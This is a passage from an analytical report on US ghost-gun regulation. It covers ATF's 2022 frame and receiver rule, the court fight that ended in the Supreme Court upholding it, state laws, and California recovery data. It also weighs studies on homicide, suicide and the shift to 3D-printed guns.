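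Criminals may have made little use of the printing files for two reasons. One is that printed guns were poor weapons. Simons and colleagues describe them as flimsy and prone to break after a few rounds, although by 2022 New York City police were warning that they had improved. The other is that nobody had much reason to print a gun while a sturdier one was available by mail. If the second reason was the main one, the low number of printed guns is weak evidence of how dangerous the files would be without the kits.

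The owners' survey is some evidence that printing was more practical than the crime figures suggest. Fletcher and colleagues estimate that 16% of the privately made guns in Americans' hands at the end of 2024 were printed, against 66% made from kits or unfinished parts. But that estimate rests on 138 owners, and about half of the guns had serial numbers. It also describes a time when printed designs were better and the 2022 rule was in force. It cannot show what a criminal in 2019 would have done if no kits had been for sale. What happened after 2022 doesn't settle that question either, because printed designs were improving in the same years that regulators began to restrict the kits.

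## 2022 to 2025: the federal rule on frames, receivers and kits

ATF proposed the rule in May 2021 and received 290,031 comments. Attorney General Merrick Garland signed it on April 11, 2022. ATF published it on April 26, and it took effect on August 24. According to ATF (2022), the rule was meant to ensure that licensed businesses mark and record every gun they handle, so that police can trace it. The agency justified the change partly with its own trace figures, in which suspected ghost guns rose from 1,758 in 2016 to 19,344 in 2021.

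ATF based the rule on a new interpretation of the Gun Control Act of 1968, without a new law from Congress. The Act regulates frames and receivers but defines neither word, so the rule would last only if judges agreed that the Act could cover kits sold online.

### A definition that most guns no longer fit

Since 1968, ATF had defined a frame or receiver as the part that houses a gun's hammer, its firing mechanism, and the bolt or breechblock that closes the rear of the barrel. Few modern guns have a single part that houses all of these. An AR-15 has its bolt in the upper half and its hammer in the lower half, and a Glock pistol has no hammer. ATF had long treated the AR-15's lower half as the receiver, but judges in several criminal cases held that it did not meet the definition. ATF warned in the rule that if other courts agreed, as many as 90% of American guns might have no regulated frame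 or receiver.

The rule fixed this by defining each term by one component. A handgun's frame is now the part that houses the component that holds back the hammer or striker before a shot. The receiver of a rifle or shotgun is the part that houses the bolt or its equivalent. Finished designs that ATF had already classified, including the AR-15, kept their old classification. Nobody challenged the new definitions in the litigation that followed, although the control on unfinished parts depends on them. ATF could hardly have regulated an unfinished Glock-type frame if a finished one did not legally count as a frame.

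### When an unfinished part counts

The more contentious change counted a "partially complete, disassembled, or nonfunctional" frame or receiver as a firearm if its maker designed it to be completed or a buyer could "readily" complete it. The rule applies the same test to a parts kit that a buyer could turn into a working gun.

ATF defined "readily" as "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though not necessarily the quickest or easiest way. It listed eight factors:

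- how long the work takes
- how difficult it is
- what knowledge and skill it requires
- what tools it requires
- whether the buyer needs more parts, and how easily they can get them
- what it costs
- how much the object has to change
- whether the work is likely to ruin it

ATF gave these factors no weights and set no time limit. That makes the test harder to design around than the old checklist of machining operations, but also makes it harder for an honest business to know whether its product is legal. A company can ask ATF for a ruling on a product but does not have to.

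The rule also lets ATF consider any jigs, tools, instructions or marketing materials that a seller supplies with a part, instead of looking at the part alone as it did before. ATF's *Definition of Frame or Receiver*, the section of the federal regulations that contains the new wording, gives examples. A blank, meaning a roughly shaped receiver, counts as a receiver if a company sells it with a matching jig, because a person with common hand tools and online instructions can readily finish it. An AR-15 blank does not count if nobody has machined or marked its critical interior areas and the seller supplies no jig, tools or instructions. The same section canceled ATF's earlier decisions that particular unfinished parts were not firearms.

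### One kit and one block of metal

Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit is an easy case. In an ATF test that the U.S. Supreme Court later described, a person who had never seen the kit before made a pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and public YouTube videos. The time, difficulty, skill and tools involved all suggest that the kit can readily be made into a pistol. The kit contained every necessary component, so a buyer did not have to find other parts or spend much more. The frame needed only small changes, and making them did not ruin it.

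ATF had run this test well before it wrote the rule. The letter reporting it is dated December 4, 2020, the month of the raid on Polymer80, according to the Department of Justice's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. The rule therefore changed less for complete kits than for frames sold alone.

By contrast, a plain block of aluminum is not a receiver under the rule, and ATF does not apply the eight factors to it. The rule excludes any object that is not yet "clearly identifiable as an unfinished component part of a weapon". The government's explanation of the rule, part of which appears in the Vermont Legislature's *DOJ and ATF Rules and Regulations Readily Converted Definition* (2024), describes such items as in a "primordial state". The exclusion applies even though a person with a computer-controlled mill and the right gun file could turn the block into a receiver with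 little skill. ATF had good reason for this limit, since a rule based only on what a machine could do with the metal would have required metal suppliers to run background checks.

It is less certain how the rule would apply to a company that sold the block, the mill and the file together. Justice Clarence Thomas, who thought the whole rule unlawful, read it as allowing ATF to consider the accompanying tools even when deciding whether an object is identifiable as an unfinished part. ATF's published examples do not include such a bundle.

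### What changed for sellers, and what stayed legal

Companies that make or sell kits or parts covered by the rule must follow ordinary gun sales law, including its requirements for licenses, serial numbers and background checks. ATF also tells dealers to record such a kit in their stock records and on the federal purchase form, as they would any other gun. Sellers could therefore no longer lawfully mail such a kit to a teenager.

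The rule also covered ghost guns that people had already built, but only once a licensed business took them in. A dealer who takes one into stock must mark it within seven days or before selling it, whichever comes first. Dealers had 60 days to mark any they already held when the rule took effect. A gunsmith who repairs one and returns it the same day doesn't have to mark it. Dealers must also keep their records for as long as they stay in business. Previously, they could destroy them after 20 years.

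ATF expected the kit provisions to affect few businesses. It counted 43 unlicensed manufacturers, 24 unlicensed dealers, and 116 licensed dealers and pawnbrokers that it thought had kits. Those numbers fit Wintemute's view that the trade had few manufacturers. ATF estimated that the whole rule would cost $14.3 million a year. It did not estimate the benefits, so there is no official forecast to compare later results with.

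The rule closed the easiest route to a ghost gun but left the more technical ones open. It did not restrict gun files, printers or mills, or sales of barrels, triggers and other ordinary parts. People could still make unmarked guns for themselves, and they could occasionally sell one from a personal collection to another resident of the same state if state law permitted it.

### The letters on rifles and pistols

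ATF sent licensed dealers letters explaining how it would apply the test. One, dated September 27, 2022, concerned AR-type receivers. Thomas later reproduced two of its pictures, which show the same kind of unfinished receiver with and without a jig and drill bits. ATF considered the receiver a firearm when it came with these items but not when it came alone. An obvious way for a company to comply was to stop supplying the jig and let customers find one elsewhere.

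ATF closed that option for pistols in a later letter, which The Firearm Blog reproduces. The agency said that partly finished frames from Polymer80, Lone Wolf and similar makers were firearms "even without any associated templates, jigs, molds, equipment, tools, instructions", because they were so nearly complete that a buyer could readily finish them without the extras.

The stricter treatment of pistols made sense if ATF's priority was crime, because most of the ghost guns police recovered were handguns. But it also makes the rule's effect harder to measure. Until ATF issued the pistol letter, a seller could argue that removing the jig was enough, so even companies trying to obey the rule may have kept selling frames after August 24, 2022.

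### On and off in the courts

The challengers sued in federal court in Texas on August 11, 2022, before the rule took effect. The original plaintiffs were a gun-rights group, two individuals and the parts company Tactical Machining. Several others soon joined them, including Polymer80, the kit sellers 80 Percent Arms and JSD Supply, and Defense Distributed. They argued that ATF had exceeded the authority Congress gave it, and they made no claim under the Second Amendment.

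Over the next three years, the courts changed the status of the disputed provisions several times.

| Date | What happened | Kit and unfinished-part provisions |
|---|---|---|
| August 24, 2022 | The rule took effect | In force |
| From September 2022 | The trial court issued a series of injunctions | Blocked for the challengers who obtained them |
| June 30, 2023 | The trial court vacated the whole rule | Struck down nationwide |
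| July 24, 2023 | The Fifth Circuit restored only the parts nobody had challenged | Still struck down |
| August 8, 2023 | The Supreme Court suspended the trial court's ruling | In force again |
| September 14, 2023 | The trial court issued a new injunction | Blocked for the challengers it protected |
| October 16, 2023 | The Supreme Court canceled that injunction | In force |
| November 9, 2023 | The Fifth Circuit held both provisions unlawful | In force, because the August order still applied |
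| March 26, 2025 | The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit | Upheld |

The provisions were void nationwide for at most 39 days, in the summer of 2023, and the ruling against them was temporarily paused during that period. The earlier injunctions may have mattered more to the trade. Some sellers had court protection for much of the rule's first year, and the companies in the case included Polymer80, the dominant brand. Researchers may therefore not find a clear break in August 2022, when the rule took effect. Steady enforcement against the whole industry probably began only with the Supreme Court's orders of August and October 2023.

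The August order passed by one vote. Howe notes in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”* (2025) that four justices would have let the trial court's ruling stand while the government appealed. Two of them, Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, later voted to uphold the rule.

The Fifth Circuit ruled broadly against ATF in *VanDerStok v. Garland*, holding that the Act does not cover parts kits or unfinished frames and receivers, however complete they are. Writing for the court, Engelhardt (2023) accused the agency of making law, which is Congress's job. He also stressed the long American tradition of making guns at home and said that the rule burdened people who did so. That overstated the effect on hobbyists, since the rule does not require them to get a license or mark the guns they keep, though it does require a background check to buy their most convenient supplies.

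### Gorsuch on unfinished objects

The Supreme Court heard the case in October 2024 and decided it five months later. In the meantime Donald Trump, who had promised to roll back gun restrictions, returned to the presidency. His vice president, JD Vance, had attacked the proposed rule in 2021. The new administration could have told the Court that it planned to withdraw the rule, but it did not.

Andrew Willinger, who runs Duke University's center on firearms law, thinks the administration's "law and order" politics outweighed its support for gun rights, especially after a health insurance executive was killed in New York in December 2024 and police arrested a suspect who had a printed gun (*VanDerStok and the Ghosts of Gun Deregulation*, The Regulatory Review, 2025). He infers this from events rather than from a documented account of the decision. The killing was also an odd argument for the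 rule, which doesn't restrict gun files or printers.

Gorsuch wrote for seven justices and began with kits. The Act's definition includes a "weapon" that someone can readily convert into a working gun, but the challengers said that a box of parts isn't yet a weapon. Gorsuch replied that "weapon" is an artifact noun, a linguist's term for a word that names something people make. Speakers often use such words for unfinished objects whose purpose is already clear. People call an IKEA table a table while it is still in pieces, and an author may ask a friend to read a "novel" that has no ending.

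Gorsuch's stronger evidence is that the Act itself counts a starter gun, which normally fires blanks at sporting events, as a weapon. A person with no special knowledge can convert one to fire bullets in less than an hour, using a tool from a hardware store. The "Buy Build Shoot" kit took no more time or skill than that, so Gorsuch reasoned that the Act covers the kit as well.

Unfinished frames were a harder problem because the phrase about ready conversion appears in the Act's clause on weapons but not in its clause on frames and receivers. Gorsuch again relied on how people use artifact nouns. He added that the Act requires a serial number on the "receiver or frame" of every firearm, a category that includes silencers, which have no frame in the usual sense. He concluded that Congress must have meant the words to cover more than finished, conventional frames. For decades, ATF had also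 treated some unfinished frames as firearms.

The challengers had said they had no "quarrel" with that older practice, and Gorsuch thought this nearly decided the case, because it meant they accepted that ATF could regulate some unfinished frames. Their real dispute was about how unfinished a frame could be and still be regulated, but they had asked the courts to rule that ATF could not regulate any unfinished frames.

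### The dissents

Thomas thought the missing phrase was decisive. Congress had used broad language for weapons, silencers and bombs but not for frames and receivers, and he argued that courts should assume the omission was deliberate. ATF had taken the same view in a New York case in January 2021, when it argued that an unfinished frame is not a firearm just because someone can readily convert it into a working one. Thomas also objected that, under the rule, a jig or an advertisement could turn an unregulated piece of metal into a firearm without changing the metal.

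Thomas also worried about AR-15s, which people can convert to automatic fire fairly easily. If an object already counts as whatever someone could convert it into, the federal law on machine guns might cover millions of ordinary rifles. Gorsuch answered that the government did not claim the power to treat rifles this way, and that the machine gun law is a separate statute with different wording.

Thomas had a serious argument on frames, and ATF's change of position made it stronger. His argument on kits was less convincing. He had to explain why a starter gun that cannot yet fire a bullet is a weapon when a box with everything needed to make a pistol is not. He answered that Congress had named starter guns as a special exception, and that they usually have a working frame, which the kits lack.

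Samuel Alito dissented for a different reason. He agreed that the Act covers a kit as complete as Polymer80's and a frame as nearly finished, but he objected to the legal test the majority used to judge the rule from those examples, because the two sides had barely argued about the test. Eight of the nine justices therefore accepted that ATF could regulate the products at the center of the trade.

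### Why individual products remained open

Alito questioned the test for a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as a whole rather than its use against a particular product. The challengers had not disputed that they could win only by showing that the rule conflicted with the Act on its face, so the majority assumed that this was the test. A single kit that the Act clearly covered was therefore enough to defeat their claim that it covered none. The majority applied the same reasoning to frames.

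Thomas thought the majority's approach was far too generous to agencies. Suppose a law regulates motorcycles and an agency defines "motorcycle" to include every motor vehicle. The definition is plainly wrong, but it might survive under that approach because some motor vehicles are motorcycles. Gorsuch essentially replied that the Court should decide the case the challengers had brought, and he left the choice of test for the future.

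The Court therefore upheld the rule without settling how far it could reach. Gorsuch compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand, where nobody can say exactly when the heap is gone. A kit that lacks important parts, or takes many hours and special equipment to finish, might not be a weapon. The Court also declined to decide how much weight ATF may give to jigs, tools and instructions. That makes the AR-type blank sold with a jig one of the applications of the rule more open to challenge, because in ATF's own examples the jig determines whether the blank counts as a receiver. The rule's application to the Polymer80 pistol frame is much less open to challenge, since the Court used that frame as its example of an unfinished frame that the Act covers.

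Kavanaugh joined the majority but was troubled by the unclear boundary between kits that count as guns and kits that don't. Prosecutors can punish a seller for failing to get a license, keep records or add serial numbers only if the seller knew the conduct was illegal. For a missing background check, they need to prove only that the seller knew the relevant facts. A seller who honestly misjudged whether a kit counted as a gun could therefore commit a crime by skipping the check. The government told the Court that it would probably not bring such a case. Sonia Sotomayor was less sympathetic and pointed out that companies in doubt could ask ATF.

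The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could settle these questions by rewriting the definition. The justices did not consider whether the rule violates the Constitution, a question a court ruled on in August 2026. Their decision also does not stop ATF from changing the rule, which it now plans to do.

### State laws and the end of Polymer80

Kit sellers faced pressure from state and city laws as well as from the federal rule. When ATF issued the rule, it listed state laws that already went further. Delaware banned possession of unfinished frames and receivers without serial numbers. Hawaii barred unlicensed people from making, buying or possessing kit-built or printed guns without serial numbers. New Jersey and Rhode Island banned possession of ghost guns, and Connecticut required people who made guns to add serial numbers issued by the state. San Diego, Los Angeles, Denver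 and Oakland also moved to ban ghost guns between September 2021 and January 2022.

These laws ban possession, while the 2022 federal rule controls businesses. Under the federal rule, a person who already had an unmarked frame at home could keep it and finish it. A possession ban also applies to that person, and to someone who prints a frame from scratch, but it is much harder to enforce because police have to find the gun or part first, whereas ATF can inspect a dealer's records.

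California matters most for judging the federal rule, because it had the largest known market and some of the best data. It passed new ghost gun laws in 2022 and 2023, adding to its 2018 serial number requirement. Smoking Gun's *Glock Named Top Manufacturer of Crime Guns in California* (2025), an article on a gun-control advocacy site, quotes the state's justice department calling them "the nation's most comprehensive ghost gun reform legislation". The department also credits lawsuits, police operations and local ordinances. A state agency has an interest in praising its own work, but the state and federal measures did overlap in time, so any fall in California's ghost gun recoveries after 2022 could be due as much to the state's measures as to ATF's.

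Polymer80, the leading company, was still a party to a brief filed at the Supreme Court on August 13, 2024, but Smoking Gun reports that it dissolved that same month. By then it had faced a federal raid, the loss of its unregulated market and growing hostility from the states, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to its closure. The company had apparently been out of business for seven months when Gorsuch used its "Buy Build Shoot" kit to explain, in the final ruling, why the rule was lawful. March 2025 is therefore a poor date to look for a sudden drop in supply.

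## 2022 to 2026: whether fewer untraceable guns reached crime

The rule on kits and unfinished parts could reduce the number of ghost guns, or make more recovered guns traceable, without reducing violence. The evidence since 2022 is much better on the number of ghost guns than on tracing or violence.

### The national count

ATF's *Privately Made Firearms Updates and New Analysis*, a chapter of the agency's study of gun trafficking, counts the suspected ghost guns that police recovered and reported to ATF's tracing center. The total was 1,629 in 2017, 8,504 in 2020, 19,273 in 2021, 27,232 in 2022 and 27,490 in 2023. Growth almost stopped in 2023, the first full year after the rule took effect.

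That plateau may hide a fall, because ATF counts conversion devices, the small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically, as ghost guns. Police reported 2,924 of them in 2022 and 5,816 in 2023. Without them, the total fell from 24,308 in 2022 to 21,674 in 2023, or by 11%. This estimate is rough because ATF's yearly counts of conversion devices add up to 8,740 for the two years, but its breakdown by type lists only 6,296 machine guns, machine gun parts and conversion devices together. Still, the devices clearly distort some of the numbers. North Dakota reported 17 ghost guns from 2017 to 2021 and 998 in the next two years, and nearly all of the 998 must have been conversion devices.

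ATF thinks the long rise in reported ghost guns reflects both more ghost guns and more police officers who can recognize one. According to the Justice Department, trace requests for guns of all kinds rose by 52% between 2017 and 2023. Reports of ghost guns rose almost 17-fold. The general growth in tracing therefore explains little of the increase, but better recognition could explain more. If recognition was still improving in 2023, the true number of ghost guns may have fallen by more than 11%.

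The larger problem is that this series ends in 2023, and the courts did not allow steady enforcement until October of that year. ATF has since published trace reports for individual states through 2025. Anyone who extends the ghost gun series will have to account for the fact that the agency made it easier for police to report ghost guns and conversion devices in August 2024.

ATF's figures also show the problem spreading beyond California, which accounted for 55% of reported ghost guns from 2017 to 2021 but 39% in 2022 and 2023. The rest of the country reported 17,105 in the first five years and 33,599 in the next two.

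### California's two totals

California has a longer and more recent data series. Its police must report every crime gun to the state within seven days of getting the details needed to trace it, and the state publishes the totals. The figures below come from the California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026).

| Year | Ghost guns | All guns without serial numbers | Guns with serial numbers |
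|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,593 | 3,369 | 42,822 |
| 2020 | 5,579 | 7,805 | 44,271 |
| 2021 | 10,969 | 13,251 | 47,221 |
| 2022 | 10,194 | 12,440 | 46,752 |
| 2023 | 8,471 | 10,603 | 46,978 |
| 2024 | 8,345 | 10,208 | 47,617 |
| 2025 | 6,940 | 8,877 | 46,288 |

People cite two figures for the decline since 2021, and both are correct. The state's headline figure of 33% covers all guns without serial numbers, including antiques made before the law required them and factory guns whose numbers someone has removed. Ghost guns alone fell by 37%. Similarly, the 2024 total is 10,208 for all guns without serial numbers and 8,345 for ghost guns alone. The ghost gun count is better for judging the rule, which did not address antiques or removed serial numbers.

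Older publications give higher totals. Giffords, a gun-control group, put the 2022 figure at 12,894 or more, a 4% rise from 2021, whereas the current series shows a 7% fall. The state's earlier reports counted records instead of guns, and police often enter the same gun twice, once as a crime gun and once as evidence. The state now removes the duplicates, which probably accounts for most of the difference.

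The decline has been uneven. Ghost gun recoveries fell by 7% in 2022, 17% in 2023, less than 2% in 2024 and 17% in 2025. They are still more than four times as high as in 2019.

Handguns account for the whole decline. California's breakdown by gun type, which covers all guns without serial numbers, shows that handguns fell by 42% between 2021 and 2025, while rifles and shotguns rose slightly, from 2,297 to 2,450. A rise in antiques could explain the increase in long guns, but the figures show no sign that homemade rifles became less common. ATF had treated unfinished pistol frames more strictly than AR-type receivers, a distinction California's law did not make. The pattern is therefore some evidence that the federal rule, or the collapse of the leading pistol-frame company, had an effect beyond that of the state law.

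### Baltimore and Polymer80

Baltimore police recovered a dozen ghost guns in 2018, more than 500 in 2022 and 309 in 2024, according to ABC News. State and city actions could also have contributed to the decline after 2022. Maryland restricted sales of unfinished frames in June 2022 and possession in March 2023, and Baltimore sued Polymer80.

Everytown reports that recoveries of guns made with frames from Polymer80, the leading brand, fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024 in the police data it collected. Recoveries of ghost guns in California fell by 18% over the same period. The two samples cover different places, and police don't always record the brand of a frame. But if Polymer80 recoveries did fall faster than ghost gun recoveries in general, some people making ghost guns were probably switching to other frames or to printing.

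David Pucino, a lawyer at Giffords, told The Trace (2024) to expect a "continuous, slow decline" rather than a sudden drop to zero if the government kept enforcing the rule. California's figures for 2025 fit that forecast.

### Whether other guns took their place

If offenders had switched to guns with serial numbers as ghost guns became scarcer, police should have recovered more of those guns. California's records allow a rough check. Ghost gun recoveries there fell by 4,029 between 2021 and 2025, so full replacement would have increased recoveries of guns with serial numbers by the same number.

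| | 2021 | 2025, with full replacement | 2025, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost guns | 10,969 | 6,940 | 6,940 |
| Guns with serial numbers | 47,221 | 51,250 | 46,288 |
| Total | 58,190 | 58,190 | 53,228 |

Recoveries of guns with serial numbers fell by 933. If these guns had fully replaced ghost guns, almost 5,000 more of them would have been recovered than actually were. The result changes somewhat if the comparison ends in 2024. By then, recoveries of ghost guns had fallen by 2,624 and recoveries of other guns had risen by 396, which would be consistent with replacement of about 15%.

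This check assumes that recoveries of ordinary guns would otherwise have stayed level, but gun violence in California fell sharply after 2021, which could have reduced the number of guns police took from people. If recoveries would otherwise have returned to their 2019 level of 42,822, the 2025 figure is about 3,500 higher than expected, enough to replace most of the missing ghost guns. But the state also notes a small upward trend since 2010. If the average growth of 2010 to 2019 had continued, police would have recovered about 46,600 ordinary guns in 2025, slightly more than they did. Partial replacement is therefore quite possible. Full replacement looks unlikely, because recoveries of ordinary guns would otherwise have had to fall by more than 10%, and they normally change little from year to year.

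Two narrower comparisons also count against large-scale switching. Someone who wants an untraceable gun can file the serial number off a factory pistol, but recoveries of guns with removed numbers fell from 1,508 in 2021 to 1,021 in 2025. The closest factory equivalent to a Polymer80 pistol is a Glock. California police recovered 8,548 Glocks with serial numbers in 2025, slightly fewer than the average for the previous two years. In Everytown's wider data, Glocks made up 24% of crime guns recovered in 2024, up from 18% five years earlier. Some of that increase could be switching, but the period includes the years when kits were still booming.

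None of these comparisons can show whether people switched from kits to printing. Police in 20 cities recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to Everytown data reported by Michigan Public (2025). But the ghost gun count already includes printed guns without serial numbers, so California's 37% decline is net of any switch.

Between 2019 and 2021, California's ghost gun recoveries rose by 9,376, and recoveries of ordinary guns rose by 4,399. If kits had mainly replaced guns that offenders would have bought elsewhere, recoveries of ordinary guns should have fallen. The pandemic-era surge in violence could have hidden some replacement, but the simplest explanation is that many of the ghost guns added to the number of guns offenders had. In that case, removing them could reduce the number of armed offenders.

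### What caused the fall

The general decline in violence explains little of the drop in ghost gun recoveries. A decline in crime or police activity should reduce recoveries of all guns, but recoveries fell by 2% for guns with serial numbers and by 37% for ghost guns, so something affected ghost guns in particular. Their share of California's crime guns fell from 18% in 2021 to 13% in 2025.

Better reporting would have pushed the numbers up. So would California's ban on possessing guns without serial numbers, because it gave police a new reason to seize them. The decline is more convincing because it happened despite both.

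The effects of the federal rule are much harder to separate from those of state laws. Newman, whose study of homicide rates appears below, describes the sequence in California. A state law requiring background checks and licensed dealers for unfinished frames and receivers took effect on June 30, 2022, eight weeks before the federal rule. More state laws took effect on January 1, 2023, including a ban on using 3D printers or computer-controlled mills to make guns without a federal manufacturing license. Cities and the state were also suing kit companies.

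The timing fits the state measures at least as well as the federal one. The federal rule can explain little of the 2022 decline, because it was in force for only four months of that year and some major sellers were fighting it with court protection. The larger fall in 2023 came in the first full year of the new state laws. In 2024, when federal enforcement had become steady, the count barely changed. It fell again in 2025, after Polymer80 had closed. The federal rule could still be the main cause if there was a delay between the sale of kits and the recovery of guns, but several other explanations also fit this pattern.

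Unlike any state law, the federal rule applied to sellers nationwide. Before it, a company in a state with no ghost gun law could mail kits to buyers in a state that had one. The state and federal measures may therefore have worked better together than either would have alone. If so, there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them.

States with no ghost gun law would be a better test of the federal rule, because it was the only new restriction there. By ATF's count, at least 17 states and the District of Columbia had passed some kind of law by late 2024, which leaves up to 33 states for comparison. But ATF's chapter gives state figures only as totals for 2017 to 2021 and for 2022 to 2023, so they cannot show whether recoveries in Texas or Florida began to fall after the rule. The state figures also include conversion devices, which make up almost half of the ghost guns that Florida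 has reported since 2017.

Old kits make every result harder to interpret. One company sold more than 200,000 kits into California by August 2023, while police there recovered about 53,000 ghost guns from all sources between 2017 and 2025. Even if all of those guns had come from that company, about 147,000 of its kits would not have been recovered. That is enough to supply recoveries at the 2025 rate for two decades, although most presumably belong to people who will never commit a crime with them. Buyers also had 15 months to stock up between ATF's proposal and the start of the rule.

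Of the guns with a recorded sale that California police recovered in 2025, 69% had been sold more than three years earlier. If ghost guns take a similar time to reach the police, many of the 6,940 recovered that year came from parts sold before the rule. Continued recoveries are therefore poor evidence that sellers are evading the law, because they would look much the same whether the supply of new kits had stopped or only shrunk.

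### Tracing the remaining guns

A rule that removes ghost guns should also make the average recovered gun easier to trace. In California, the share of crime guns that the state could match to a recorded sale rose from 26% in 2021 to 31% in 2025. The drop of 4,029 in ghost guns explains only about two of those five percentage points. Better records probably explain most of the rest, since California did not keep sales records for most rifles and shotguns until 2014.

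The number of guns that the state could match to a sale also rose, from 15,682 to 17,343. The state was finding records for more of the guns with serial numbers, even though total recoveries of those guns fell over the same period. The rise therefore does not mean that offenders switched from ghost guns to traceable ones.

ATF often cannot trace a gun even when it has a serial number. It counted 56,382 crime guns recovered by California police in 2023 and could not link 22,295 of them to a documented sale in the United States. The state recorded about 10,600 guns without serial numbers that year. So about half of the guns that ATF failed to trace probably had serial numbers, and eliminating ghost guns would not have made them traceable.

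### Homicide

California's firearm homicide rate fell by 35% in the three years to 2024, to the lowest level on record. The California Office of Gun Violence Prevention's *A Strategic Plan to Sustain California's Record Progress Against Gun Violence* (2026) partly credits ghost gun laws. It gives at least as much credit to outreach programs for people at high risk of shooting someone or being shot, and to efforts to take guns from people under court orders. The office wrote the plan to argue for continued funding of those programs, so it had reason to emphasize them.

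It also makes a good argument that the improvement was specific to guns. Homicides by other means stayed roughly stable, while a general fall in crime would be expected to reduce them too. But gun homicides were also falling across the country in these years, including in places with no ghost gun law.

The size of the 35% fall in gun homicides is a reason to doubt that the decline in ghost guns was the main cause. Between 2021 and 2024, California's ghost gun recoveries fell by 2,624, or about 4% of all the crime guns police recovered in 2021. If ghost guns were used in killings in proportion to their share of recoveries, and nobody replaced the missing ones with other guns, this drop would explain a fall of about 4% in gun homicides. The effect would be larger if the people most likely to kill were also the most likely to use ghost guns, as the Oakland research suggested, but it would have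 to be many times larger to explain most of the decline.

The most direct study of ghost gun laws found a much bigger effect. *Tracking the Untraceable* (Newman, 2025), a Duke University paper, used data from 2013 to 2023 to examine nine states that required serial numbers or background checks for gun parts: California, Connecticut, Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, Nevada, New Jersey, New York and Washington. Newman used a statistical model to control for lasting differences between states and changes that affected all nine in the same year, then measured how homicide rates differed once a state's law was in force.

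Gun homicides were lower by 1.28 per 100,000 people a year, or about 30%, after a law took effect. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.15 to 2.40. Homicides without guns rose by 0.22 per 100,000, which would offset about a sixth of the benefit and suggests that some killers used other weapons instead. Total homicides fell by 1.07 per 100,000, or 18%, a result just short of statistical significance. Leaving out Nevada, where one of the measures fluctuated sharply, made the estimated fall in gun homicides larger.

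Newman calls this strong evidence that the laws caused the reduction but doubts its size. According to Everytown's *The Supply Side of Violence*, ghost guns made up only about 4% of the crime guns that police traced nationally from 2017 to 2023. Even in California at the 2021 peak, they made up 18%. A law that eliminated every ghost gun could hardly cut gun homicide by 30% unless killers used them far more often than other offenders did. Newman suggests that the low end of the interval, a reduction of less than 4%, is more believable. That is close to the reduction one would expect from ghost guns' national share of traced crime guns.

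The comparison between states has a more basic weakness. New Jersey, Washington and Connecticut passed their laws in 2018 and 2019, and the other six followed between October 2021 and June 2022. After that, the study had no state without a law for comparison. Much of the result therefore depends on 2020 and 2021, when gun homicide surged nationally and only the three early states had laws. Illinois and Maryland have much higher rates of gun homicide than those three, so the same percentage surge adds more deaths per 100,000 people there. That difference could appear in the model's estimates as a benefit of the early laws. With only nine states, the confidence intervals may also be too narrow.

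The study can't measure the federal rule's effect. The rule began applying in all nine states on the same day, so the model counts any change it caused as part of the nationwide trend.

Newman's analysis of California's history is evidence against the nine-state result. If ghost guns caused many killings, gun homicide in California, which had by far the most ghost guns, should have risen relative to the rest of the country as they spread. Instead, California's gun homicide rate fell relative to the national rate from 2017 to 2019 and then rose only slightly until 2021. Newman concludes that these trends give no evidence that ghost guns raised the homicide rate. Something else may have been holding California's rate down, but it is hard to see how restricting ghost guns could prevent so many deaths if their spread had caused few.

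Newman also looked for a larger effect among people under 21, the group most likely to want a ghost gun because federal law bars licensed dealers from selling them handguns. In Baltimore, 41% of people arrested with ghost guns between January 2023 and April 2024 were under 21 or connected to a case involving someone who was. Yet the nine-state study found no statistically significant fall in gun homicides of people aged 12 to 20. Victims' ages are an imperfect guide to shooters' ages, and the numbers are small, but a real effect should have been easiest to find in this group.

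### Suicide

Jemar Bather, a biostatistician at New York University, and colleagues compared the rate of ghost gun recoveries in each of California's 58 counties with gun deaths there the following year. Their preprint, *Ghost Gun Recovery and Firearm Deaths in California, 2014-2023*, adjusted for how urban each county was and how segregated it was by income and race.

The published version found that for every 20 ghost guns recovered per 100,000 people, the firearm suicide rate was 6.4% higher the next year. It found no significant link with firearm homicides or total firearm deaths, according to the NYU School of Global Public Health's *Ghost Gun Recoveries Associated with Suicide Rates in California* (2026). The preprint, by contrast, had also reported a 5% increase in total firearm deaths. Gothamist's *Ghost guns tied to higher suicide rates but not homicides* (2026) reports that the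 suicide link appeared among men, white people and Hispanic people but not among women, Black people or Asian people.

A difference of 20 per 100,000 is large. Statewide, California's ghost gun recoveries fell by about half that much, from about 28 per 100,000 people in 2021 to about 18 in 2025. If the link between recoveries and firearm suicide were causal, and held for decreases as well as increases, that decline would have reduced the firearm suicide rate by about 3%.

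Bather's explanation, quoted in MindSite News' *Ghost Guns, Made at Home on 3-D Printers* (2026), is that ghost guns let people avoid background checks and waiting periods, which can put time between a suicidal impulse and the means to act on it. This is plausible for someone who already has a kit or can buy a finished ghost gun nearby, but less so for someone who has to order a kit, wait for the mail and build the gun.

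*Study Claims 'Ghost Guns' Not Linked to Increase Homicides* (2026), from the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, objects that the researchers apparently did not examine the overall suicide rate, so more people may have used guns without more people dying by suicide. The objection is fair, but guns are deadlier than most other methods, so a shift to guns would probably cause some additional deaths. Diana Silver, one of the study's authors, has said that it found an association, not a cause.

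There is also little direct evidence of people killing themselves with ghost guns. Police reported 54,722 ghost guns to ATF in 2022 and 2023 and linked only 118 of them to a completed suicide. They have less reason to trace a gun when they already know who fired it, so the true number is surely higher. But the county figures could also reflect something the study did not adjust for, such as a rise in all gun buying during the pandemic, which would have put more ordinary guns in homes too.

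## 2024 to 2026: printed guns and laws aimed at 3D printers

By 2024 a Californian who wanted an untraceable pistol could no longer easily order a kit. But a printer that could make the frame cost as little as $250, and the files were online. Everytown says pressure on kits accelerated the move to printing. New York and California have since passed laws that would require 3D printers to detect gun parts and block their printing. The case for those laws depends partly on how many people have switched from kits to printing.

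### What police have found

The most useful count is still Everytown's, which covers 20 cities. Police there recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024. There is no federal figure to check this against. A 2025 Justice Department report said criminals were using printed guns more often, but ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) notes that it did not say how many ghost guns were printed.

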